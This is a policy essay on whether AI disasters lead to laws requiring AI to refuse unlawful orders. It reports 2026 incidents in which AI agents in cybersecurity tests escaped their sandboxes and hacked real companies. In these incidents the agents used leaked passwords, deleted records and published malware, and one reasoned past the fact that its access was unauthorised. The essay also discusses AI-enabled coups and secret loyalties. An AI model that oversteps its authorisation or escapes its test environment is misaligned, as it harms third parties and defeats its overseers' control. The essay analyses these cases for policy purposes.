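The first disclosure concerned a test in which OpenAI gave AI agents difficult hacking exercises on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards removed. The agents got online and looked for the answers. From 10 July they used leaked passwords and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than a thousand.

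Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test four days later and said so publicly on 21 July.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Two hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). One model had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, and had deleted some of the company's records. Another had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In September Anthropic added a fourth case,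 from January.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that configuration errors had left the Anthropic and Meta models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had reached it on their own. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May (Willison, 2026).

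Most of this became public because the developers had kept detailed records and chose to search them. Even so, Google confirmed its break-ins four months after they happened. A government agency that had misused an AI agent would have much less reason to search its records.

### Would a duty to follow the law have stopped them?

These cases concern only one half of law-following AI, the duty to avoid illegal means. The developers had told their models to attack practice targets, which is legal, but the models also attacked other people's computers while carrying out those orders. A rule that covered only unlawful orders would not have prevented this, because the orders were lawful.

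At least one of OpenAI's agents wrote that using the leaked password was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then went back to its goal. The agent might have stopped if it had been instructed to obey the law, or it might have overridden that instruction in the same way.

OpenAI thinks impossible tasks were part of the cause. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up. Government agencies could have the same problem even if nobody meant to break the law or gave an illegal order. For example, if an official gave an AI agent a tax recovery target that it could not meet lawfully, the agent might meet it unlawfully.

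Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see what might have stopped its models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. In the replays, it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This is encouraging for law-following AI, since authorisation is the main difference between a security test and a crime.

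Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, did worse. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. It continued when researchers made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

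An agent like this could sincerely try to follow a rule against hacking and still hack, because it misjudges the facts that make the rule apply. In many criminal cases, a court can treat someone who deliberately avoided confirming an obvious fact as having known it. A drafter would need an equivalent for AI, such as a duty to stop and ask a person when there are signs that a target is real.

Anthropic also admits that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, and its testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. That weakens the case for letting an agency deploy an agent solely because it passed a test.

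### A switch for the government

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas brought the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) before the House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a company to slow a system down or switch it off, and fine the company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

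The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. But it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical break-in would therefore not appear to trigger the emergency power.

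This bill places a duty on companies but gives the power to the government. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. Order-refusal rules, by contrast, are meant to limit what a government can do with AI.

The bill might even discourage refusals. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by acting against their instructions in a "high-stakes context". Suppose an official orders an AI agent that helps run a power grid to cut off a city whose mayor has criticised the President, and the agent refuses. Because the agent disobeyed its operator, the department might treat the refusal as a loss of control and order the company to shut the agent down.

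The company could reply that it had trained the agent to refuse, so the agent was pursuing a goal its developer intended. The drafters didn't settle whose intention counts when the two conflict. Their clause on interference with shutdown protects only "lawful" instructions, and adding that word here would remove most of the problem.

### Audits, inventories and a ban

A second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would also need an assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill's sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

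Like California's SB 53, the bill contains no general duty to refuse, but it would require developers to keep any promises about refusals that they made in their plans. It goes a little further than SB 53 because a Commerce official would set minimum requirements for these plans. That official might be able to require developers to train AI not to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the bill lists as a possible cause of catastrophe. It would be harder to require AI to refuse unlawful orders from officials, since the bill's list of crimes covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight.

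Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill focuses on identifying which AI agents are running. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built them and cutting off their access. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, describes these standards as guidance for organisations generally, though federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

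The bill's standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill wouldn't require agents to refuse any orders, but if the logs recorded orders as well as actions, supporters of order-refusal rules could use them to count unlawful orders, a count they currently lack.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the most drastic bill on 3 September, citing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

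The agency would also supervise the removal of "dangerous capabilities", including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. An AI system without that ability would not need to refuse an order to use it. Removing capabilities works less well against most abuses of government power, though, because an agent needs the same skills to audit a tax return for revenge as to audit one honestly.

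Outside Congress, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Paris Call is a declaration rather than a law, so it can't require anyone to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Main requirement | Duty to refuse | Status in early December |
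|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Companies must be able to shut systems down | No | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Published safety plans and outside audits | Only if a plan or regulation includes one | Not law; sponsors revising it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause | No, but some capabilities removed | Not law |
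| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Standards for tracking and controlling agents | No | Not law |
| Paris Call | 9 November | Nothing binding; it is a declaration | No | Signed |

### Bills that were already waiting

The first bill, Lieu's Kill Switch Act, came soon after the OpenAI incident, but the incident can't be the reason he had it drafted. The text on his website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

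On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites both this earlier episode and the OpenAI break-in as problems the bill addresses.

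The FRONTIER Act has an even longer history, since it grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft dated 2 June. Outside Congress, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure, that the heads of the leading AI companies broadly agreed on a rough approach to regulation.

The Stop Rogue AI Act may also have begun under another name. In the sponsors' announcement, a supporter from the security company Palo Alto Networks called it the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act". That name could date from before the break-ins, when a less dramatic title would have seemed sufficient, or just from an earlier draft that summer.

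All this fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs. Most of the ideas predated the break-ins, which gave these sponsors a vivid example and a reason to act quickly.

### Has attention faded?

Public interest took a couple of years to fade after the disasters Kahn studied, so four and a half months is too short to tell whether it will fade this time, as Downs would expect.

New disclosures also kept the story in the news. On 7 August senators cited the Meta incident in demanding federal testing standards, saying they could not wait for "a more consequential incident" (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026)). Lieu said in a television interview that Congress needed to pass his bill in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In November he was still pressing Congress to pass it by the end of the year. On 19 November Trahan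 published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep their own stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

This doesn't prove that the break-ins sustained the interest. Lieu's party won control of the House in November, which could also have sustained it. Timing is a poor guide too, because the disclosures were so close together that any bill introduced between late July and mid-September would have come at most about five weeks after one.

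Lieu's office cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Without results for the same question from before July, the survey can't show whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind. Support for an off switch also doesn't mean that voters want software to refuse an official's orders.

Repeated incidents could make new laws more or less likely in the long run. By September a model hacking a company was no longer new, so on Birkland's view each case should draw less attention. DeLeo and colleagues would instead expect the accumulated experience to help.

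### Too early, or too small?

There is a reasonable case that near misses can move Congress. Three of the four bills in the table have sponsors from both parties. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which will help him get a vote. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said AI development should slow down, so the industry may resist less than the railroads did after East Palestine.

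The four event-driven AI laws described earlier came six to 20 months after the events that prompted them. On the same schedule, a federal law would come between January 2027 and March 2028, so the lack of one by December is not yet a failure.

The sceptics can point to members of Congress from both parties who told the Associated Press in mid-September that they expected nothing to pass. By then Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce his own kill-switch bill, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced a broader AI safety bill. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

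Warner evidently didn't think that more than a thousand AI agents hacking a company was such a moment. OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot" three weeks earlier. Introducing a bill is also easy for a legislator, and Congress passes only a small share of them. All the bills in the table will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

So far the evidence fits the sceptics' view better, but we would see the same evidence if a law were on its way. If Congress passes the Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act in 2027, that would be good evidence that a near miss can speed up an existing bill. It would be weaker evidence about order-refusal rules, because when the break-ins happened, supporters of those rules had sample clauses in a law review but no bill ready to introduce in Congress two days later.

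## What decides the content of a rule written after a disaster?

A disaster can push lawmakers to act, but what they write depends largely on which drafts already exist, which other causes people attach to the event, what the legislature has the power to do, and which remedy sounds most convincing. Any of these can lead to a law that doesn't address what went wrong. An AI disaster could therefore produce a law that has nothing to do with unlawful orders, or even one that forbids AI systems to refuse orders.

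### Drafts written before the event

President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until July 2004, so Congress could not have based the Act on its findings. Birkland writes that many, perhaps most, of the Act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The Clinton administration had also asked for some of the wiretapping powers in the 1990s. One provision let federal investigators delay telling people about searches of their homes, and it applied to any federal crime, not just terrorism.

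The September 11 hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got past weak cockpit doors, and Congress dealt with both problems in later legislation. But Birkland found that the debate on aviation security also spread to older ideas, such as better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport workers. Specialists used the attacks to bundle measures they had wanted for years.

The bill that became the Oil Pollution Act also predated the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina introduced it on 16 March 1989, eight days before the ship ran aground, according to a timeline from the US ocean agency, NOAA.

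After the spill, lawmakers still disagreed about what the law should contain. The Senate passed its version in August 1989 and the House in November, but *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported in June 1990 that the two chambers had made little progress in reconciling them. According to The Texas Observer (1990), two provisions held up the bill. The oil industry opposed one that would require tankers to have double hulls and wanted the other, which would override strict state laws on liability.

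Crow thought new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to agree. The Act that passed in August 1990 required double hulls on new tankers and left the state laws in place, so the industry lost on both points. Existing drafts gave Congress a starting point, and the new accidents probably helped settle the disputed clauses.

Supporters of order-refusal rules have sample clauses, but a committee in a hurry will look first at bills that members have already introduced.

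### The thalidomide law

From the late 1950s, doctors in West Germany and many other countries gave pregnant women the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 babies. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the company for better evidence that it was safe. The drug law of 1938 already gave her that power.

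Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices. His bill would have forced companies to share their patents with competitors after a few years and to prove that new drugs worked. A Senate committee was weakening the bill in July 1962 when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. Congress then passed a stronger version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

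The law's best-known requirement, that companies show a drug is effective, would not have protected anyone from thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Other parts of the law, such as new rules on testing drugs on patients, addressed the disaster more directly, because the company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. The final law left out patent sharing, which had nothing to do with birth defects and would have cost the industry a great deal.

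An order-refusal rule could pass in the same way, after an AI disaster in which nobody had given an unlawful order. The rule might still be useful, as Kefauver's effectiveness requirement was when it later helped the agency remove hundreds of useless medicines from sale. But opponents can also exploit a mismatch between a rule and the disaster, as they did with the two-person crew mandate after the East Palestine derailment. Kefauver's requirement was already part of a drug bill when the scandal broke, and few legislators wanted to vote against drug safety. An order-refusal rule would similarly need to be in a wider AI bill before the disaster, and its supporters would have to stop negotiators from dropping it to satisfy the executive branch.

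### What Congress could do after Columbine

In April 1999 two students murdered 12 other students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that journalists and members of Congress gave much the same explanations for the shooting. They blamed guns, violent games and music, lax parents, communities that neglected young people, and a lack of money for prevention programmes. The laws Congress passed were much narrower, concentrating on harsher penalties for school shooters and on money for school security and violence prevention.

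Birkland argues that Congress legislated where it could. The First Amendment prevents it from tightly restricting games and music, and local governments run the schools. Congress had the legal power to pass some gun controls but lacked the votes. The Senate narrowly approved background checks for sales at gun shows, but the House blocked them.

Congress clearly has power over what federal agencies buy and how they spend money, but its power to make software override the President's reading of the law is much less certain. If an AI agent carried out an unlawful order, the easiest laws to pass afterward would therefore be ones that fund inspectors, require agencies to keep logs, or put duties on suppliers.

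State legislatures have fewer options. California, for example, generally can't dictate how a federal agency runs its AI agents. If a federal AI agent caused the harm, the state could require the AI used by its own police and tax officials to refuse unlawful orders, but that rule would not bind the federal agency responsible.

### The pilots who had enough hours

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 slowed too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn the pilots that the wings were about to lose lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose, but the captain pulled the column back. The plane hit a house about 27 seconds after the warning began, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

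The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, named the captain's response as the probable cause. The safety issues listed in its report include fatigue, stall training and pilots' records, but not minimum flying hours.

Lawmakers nevertheless responded to the findings by proposing to require airline pilots to have at least 1,500 hours of flying time, according to AVweb's *Colgan Air, FAA, Lawmakers Respond To NTSB Findings*. Congress enacted the requirement in August 2010. Until then, airlines could hire a first officer, the second pilot in the cockpit, with about 250 hours.

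| Pilot | Hours when Colgan hired them | Hours at the time of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 618 | 3,379 |
| First officer | 1,470 | 2,244 |

Both pilots had passed 1,500 hours well before the crash. If the rule had existed when Colgan hired them, the captain would have needed another 882 hours and the first officer another 30. She would also have needed a more advanced certificate. The captain's four failed flight tests for pilot certificates and ratings were a more specific warning, and he had left two of them off his job application.

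Inexperience was still an easy explanation to believe. About six minutes before the crash, the cockpit recorder captured the first officer saying that she had never seen icing conditions before she joined the airline. Legislators can also write a minimum number of flight hours into a statute in one line, and anyone can check whether a pilot meets it. The main pilots' union had lobbied for stricter qualifications long before the accident, according to an article in its own magazine, *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026).

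The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had set up an expert committee on the issue in July 2010, but the President signed the Act before the committee reported. The agency later estimated that the new requirement for first officers would cost $6.4 billion over 20 years, with "no identifiable accident benefits". It reduced the cost to about $4.1 billion by giving credit for military training and aviation degrees and lowering the minimum age. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) also required new training in skills such as recovering from a stall. The agency expected this training, together with a requirement that first officers qualify on each type of aircraft, to cost $313 million and bring safety benefits worth $577 million.

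The union credits the 1,500-hour rule with most of a 99.8% fall in the airline death rate. Reason points out that the rule took effect only in July 2013, while the union's own chart shows no passenger deaths in 2011 and 2012. However, FAA analysts found three accidents in which neither pilot would have met the new standards, and they thought more experience would have made a difference. The Air Current suggests the rule may also have improved safety indirectly, by putting pilots in a stronger position to push back. The 2010 Act also dealt with several real causes of the crash, including fatigue and poor checks on pilots' records.

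After an AI disaster, the equivalent of requiring a minimum number of flying hours might be requiring a minimum score on a refusal test. A legislator could explain the requirement in a sentence, and a company could prove it had complied. But the requirement would do little good if the agent involved in the disaster had passed the test and then carried out an unlawful order that looked like routine work.

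### Leicht's case against waiting for a shock

In *Against Wake-Up Calls* (March 2025), Leicht argues that people who expect a disaster to bring good AI rules are taking a large risk. He compares them to the French planners of the 1930s, who recognised the danger from Germany and responded by strengthening the Maginot Line, which German tanks bypassed in 1940.

Leicht expects the first big AI shock to be a poor guide to the most serious dangers. Developers try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the harm that gets through may be more ordinary, such as a damaging deepfake. The EU's response to the Grok scandal fits this prediction, since it banned AI-made sexual images but did not address unlawful orders. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of an AI think tank, similarly argues that the release of Claude Fable 5 briefly got policymakers' attention,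 but that they were still worried about the wrong risks. The writer acknowledges a professional stake in this view.

A panel in Dublin in 2026 also discussed which shocks might lead governments to regulate AI. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the panel concentrated on cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure such as banks. Abuse of power by an official using an AI agent was not one of its main topics.

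People may also discover AI's role too late. A cyberattack that relied heavily on AI could look like the work of unusually capable criminals, so Leicht thinks legislators would respond with better firewalls rather than rules for AI. Investigators might take years to trace an engineered disease to its source. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a hypothetical AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest.

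Events since Leicht wrote give mixed support to this argument. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents within days. But OpenAI had the records, and nobody would have similar records if a criminal group ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on AI's role.

Leicht worries most that the first response will fix everyone's position. Once politicians have taken sides and passed a law, he expects a later, more relevant disaster to change much less. The 1,500-hour rule is evidence for his view. It remains in force although regional airlines have campaigned to loosen it, and in 2022 the FAA refused to let one airline hire graduates of its own training programme with 750 hours. But a second disaster does sometimes change the first response, as happened when Congress strengthened its ship-radio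 law two years after passing it and rewrote the 1938 drug law in 1962.

He was probably too pessimistic about near misses, which he expected to attract very little political attention. The break-ins of summer 2026 were near misses, and they helped put several bipartisan bills on the agenda, though none has passed.

### Preparing the response

Leicht still wants supporters of AI rules to prepare for shocks, by getting better at identifying AI's role in a disaster while people are paying attention and by forming alliances with groups that a disaster could suddenly make influential, such as trade unions and researchers on AI ethics. The post about the imaginary hospital deaths similarly argues that people will recognise a warning only if someone has already explained the danger to them.

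Preparation gives a group more influence over the content of a law, whether or not the group has correctly diagnosed the problem. The pilots' union had a position before the Colgan crash, campaigned alongside the victims' families, and co-chaired the FAA's expert committee. It still successfully defends the resulting rule. But the union steered the law towards what its members already wanted, which was not the main lesson of the accident report.

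To prepare, supporters of order-refusal rules would need to find members of Congress to introduce a bill and win over civil liberties groups, civil servants' unions and military lawyers. They would also want agencies to log the orders they give to AI agents. Opponents are better prepared in one respect, because the government has already written non-refusal clauses for its contracts.

### Four possible triggers

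The law most likely to follow an AI disaster in the United States would depend heavily on the kind of disaster. The table applies the four influences to hypothetical events, assuming Congress passes a law.

| Trigger | Likeliest rule | Likely drafters | Would it cover orders from the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Models must refuse to help make dangerous pathogens | Congressional committees, borrowing from developers' safety policies | No, with exemptions for government laboratories |
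| Cyberattack run by AI agents | Powers to shut systems down, incident reports and tracking of agents | Sponsors of the bills already in Congress | No |
| Unlawful mass surveillance by a government | Limits on officials, court approval and logs | Judiciary and intelligence committees, with civil liberties groups | Yes, but the duty would probably fall on officials |
| Failed military operation blamed on an AI's refusal | A ban on refusals | The Pentagon and the armed services committees | Yes, by requiring the system to obey them |

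A biological attack would probably lead to a content-refusal rule, because leading developers already train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and legislators could make that practice a duty. Congress might also require companies that manufacture DNA to check their customers' orders. Government scientists who work on vaccines and defences would ask for an exemption, with good reason. If the attacker had used an open-weight model and trained it to stop refusing, the refusal rule, like the 1,500-hour rule, would not have prevented the disaster that led to it.

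After a cyberattack by AI agents, Congress could start from the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would probably go no further toward law-following AI than requiring developers to stop their agents from entering computers without permission. American intelligence agencies break into foreign computers as part of their work, so they would insist on an exemption.

Mass surveillance is the only one of the four triggers that would directly support an order-refusal rule, but recent history suggests that Congress would restrain officials rather than require AI to refuse orders. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Two years later Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with phone companies and required the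 agency to get a court's approval to obtain particular ones. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, was a main author of the new law.

The phone records also show how hard it could be for an AI agent to recognise an unlawful order. The government had relied on a section of the Patriot Act, and judges on the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved the collection. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the section had never authorised it. An AI agent ordered to collect the records in 2012 would have found valid court orders approving the collection. A rule limited to flagrant crimes, or to orders that a court had already held unlawful, would not have required the agent to refuse.

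### If an AI's refusal gets the blame

Suppose an AI system controls the air defences of an American base. It mistakes an attacking drone for a civilian aircraft and refuses an order to fire, and 30 soldiers die. All four influences on the law's content would then favour banning refusals.

GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 already contains wording for the ban, and Congress could copy it into the annual defence bill. Congress clearly has power over military purchasing, and the President would have good reason to sign. Supporters could extend the ban from weapons to all government AI agents, including those that run prisons or choose whom to audit. The Patriot Act's rule on searches similarly extended beyond terrorism.

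It would also address the wrong problem. The system in this example failed because it misidentified an aircraft. If the system could not refuse orders, an officer who made the same kind of mistake could destroy an airliner. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian passenger plane they had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people.

Leicht's worry about late discovery would hardly apply to a disaster blamed on an AI's refusal. A military that blames a refusal for its soldiers' deaths has good reason to publish the AI's logs, whereas an agency that has used AI for illegal surveillance has good reason to hide them. The public could therefore hear about a harmful refusal within days, but about an unlawful order only years later.

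Wrong refusals could be much more common than right ones, because most orders are lawful. Suppose that military AI agents receive 100,000 orders a year, of which 10 are plainly unlawful, and that they refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones. On average, they would rightly refuse 9.5 orders and wrongly refuse about 100, so roughly 91% of their refusals would be mistakes. Right refusals would outnumber wrong ones only if the agents refused fewer than about one lawful order in 10,500. Most mistakes would do little damage, because an officer could overrule the system or use another weapon, but one fatal mistake might be enough to start a campaign to ban AI refusals.

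Supporters of order-refusal rules could prepare for a fatal refusal by drafting a bill that requires an AI agent to refuse plainly unlawful orders and carry out all others, with a quick appeal to a human lawyer in doubtful cases. They could model it on China's testing standard and the military law on orders, which both already penalise wrong refusals. If a refusal then led to soldiers' deaths, the bill's sponsors could offer Congress stricter limits on mistakes as an alternative to a complete ban. They would have a better chance if the bill was already in Congress when the deaths occurred.

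## Could the disaster that justifies the rule also prevent it?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wants governments to regulate AI, says the head of a leading AI company privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because governments would then regulate. Russell hasn't named the person, so nobody can check the account. He told the story in New Delhi in early 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Gardels's essay *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* gives a fuller version from a podcast, in which the alternative is that governments stay out and a "much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" comes later.

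Russell wants governments to act now. In February he accused them of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting companies gamble with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, another well-known AI scientist, also expects an AI "Chernobyl", according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

The unnamed executive assumes that a government will still be able and willing to respond after the disaster. That is reasonable when a company's product fails, but much less reasonable when an AI causes a disaster by following unlawful orders, because the government may have given those orders.

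### How obedient AI could end the chance to learn

An order-refusal rule mainly restrains people in power. In the worst case it is meant to prevent, those people, or a small group close to them, use obedient AI to seize power illegally. They would then control the legislature that would pass the rule, the courts that would apply it and the investigators who would find out what happened. The disaster that best justifies the rule could therefore make it impossible to adopt.

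This argument depends on how much a seizure of power needs people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI, describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government or let others do so if it mistreats them or their communities. Automation weakens both checks, and AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grow.

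South Korea showed how much human reluctance can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the public's resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with making the quick vote possible. That July, the Assembly passed a law to keep troops and police out of its building during martial law unless the Speaker lets them in.

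The Assembly could learn from the attempt only because the attempt failed. If drones had sealed the building and an AI agent had used phone data to find members on their way there, the vote might never have happened.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders of a government or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then trust. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

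An order-refusal rule would help most against AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, since it would forbid agencies to use them. A system with a secret loyalty might pass an agency's tests, so finding the loyalty would require inspecting how the developer trained the system. A rule limited to government agents also wouldn't cover a company's own systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model, and members of the group begin to use it to gather power. A legislature would have to extend the rule to developers' internal use to cover such a case.

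A leader ready to seize power could also break the rule by ordering staff to replace law-following agents with obedient ones. But this would take time and require engineers, any of whom could refuse or tell somebody.

### How long would it last?

The military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973 ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of dictatorship, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts. The new rulers reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. They dissolved Congress within two weeks. The courts rejected nearly all petitions on behalf of detainees, and in 1978 the junta gave itself an amnesty for most of its crimes up to then.

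Chile eventually recovered, partly because other officers refused to help its dictator, Augusto Pinochet. When he lost a referendum on his rule in October 1988, he asked the other members of the junta for emergency powers, and they turned him down. The head of the air force had already told reporters that Pinochet had lost.

A dictator with automated forces might not need the other officers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots, and use them to put down uprisings. The paper also considers a "self-coup" by people already in office. A seizure of power that lasts 17 years only delays a law, so the greater danger may be that AI would remove the ways in which dictatorships have ended.

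### Abuses that stay secret

*Law-Following AI* contains a second hypothetical, set in 2032, in which a president is losing to a senator but would beat his running mate. She secretly uses an AI adviser to order a team of military AI agents to kill the senator. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hackers.

Congress would have a reason to legislate the morning after the murder. But if the false trail worked, lawmakers would blame a foreign government and might then give more money and power to the military AI agents that committed it.

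In that example the adviser can pass orders straight to the agents, so no officer needs to know about the plot. The scholars add that AI henchmen might bribe or intimidate legislators, judges and police, and destroy evidence better than a person could. The scholars don't claim that today's systems can do all this reliably.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six systems already in use, including Lavender, which the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and a police platform that China uses in Xinjiang. Its sources include investigative journalism, audits and official statements, so secrecy did not completely hide these systems. But much of what the public knows about Lavender came from Israeli intelligence officers who talked to journalists. If AI agents replace such officers, fewer people will be able to tell journalists what they know.

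The study also found that fragmented systems escape oversight because nobody is in charge of the whole. A city council, for example, may see only its own contract for cameras that read licence plates, even though police elsewhere can search the results.

Exposure also helps only if someone has the power to act on it. Amsterdam tested an algorithm called SlimmeCheck on welfare applications and dropped it after the pilot showed bias. Human Rights Watch exposed the Xinjiang platform, but the people the platform tracked had no council or court that could stop it.

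### Would a smaller abuse come first?

An official who wanted to misuse AI agents would probably start with something small, such as a few tax audits, and might get caught. Past surveillance scandals became public and led to laws, so a rule requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders might not have to wait for a coup.

An elected leader who removes limits on presidential power step by step also gives opponents more time than an army that takes over in a night. Davidson discussed the difference between such an executive coup and a military one in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk. Voters can interrupt the slower process, as they did in Poland. The governing party there spent eight years bringing the courts under political influence, then lost its majority in 2023. The new government struggled to undo the changes because a president allied with that party blocked its bills. The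 extra time is most useful near the beginning, though, because later the leader may already control the majority needed to pass an order-refusal rule.

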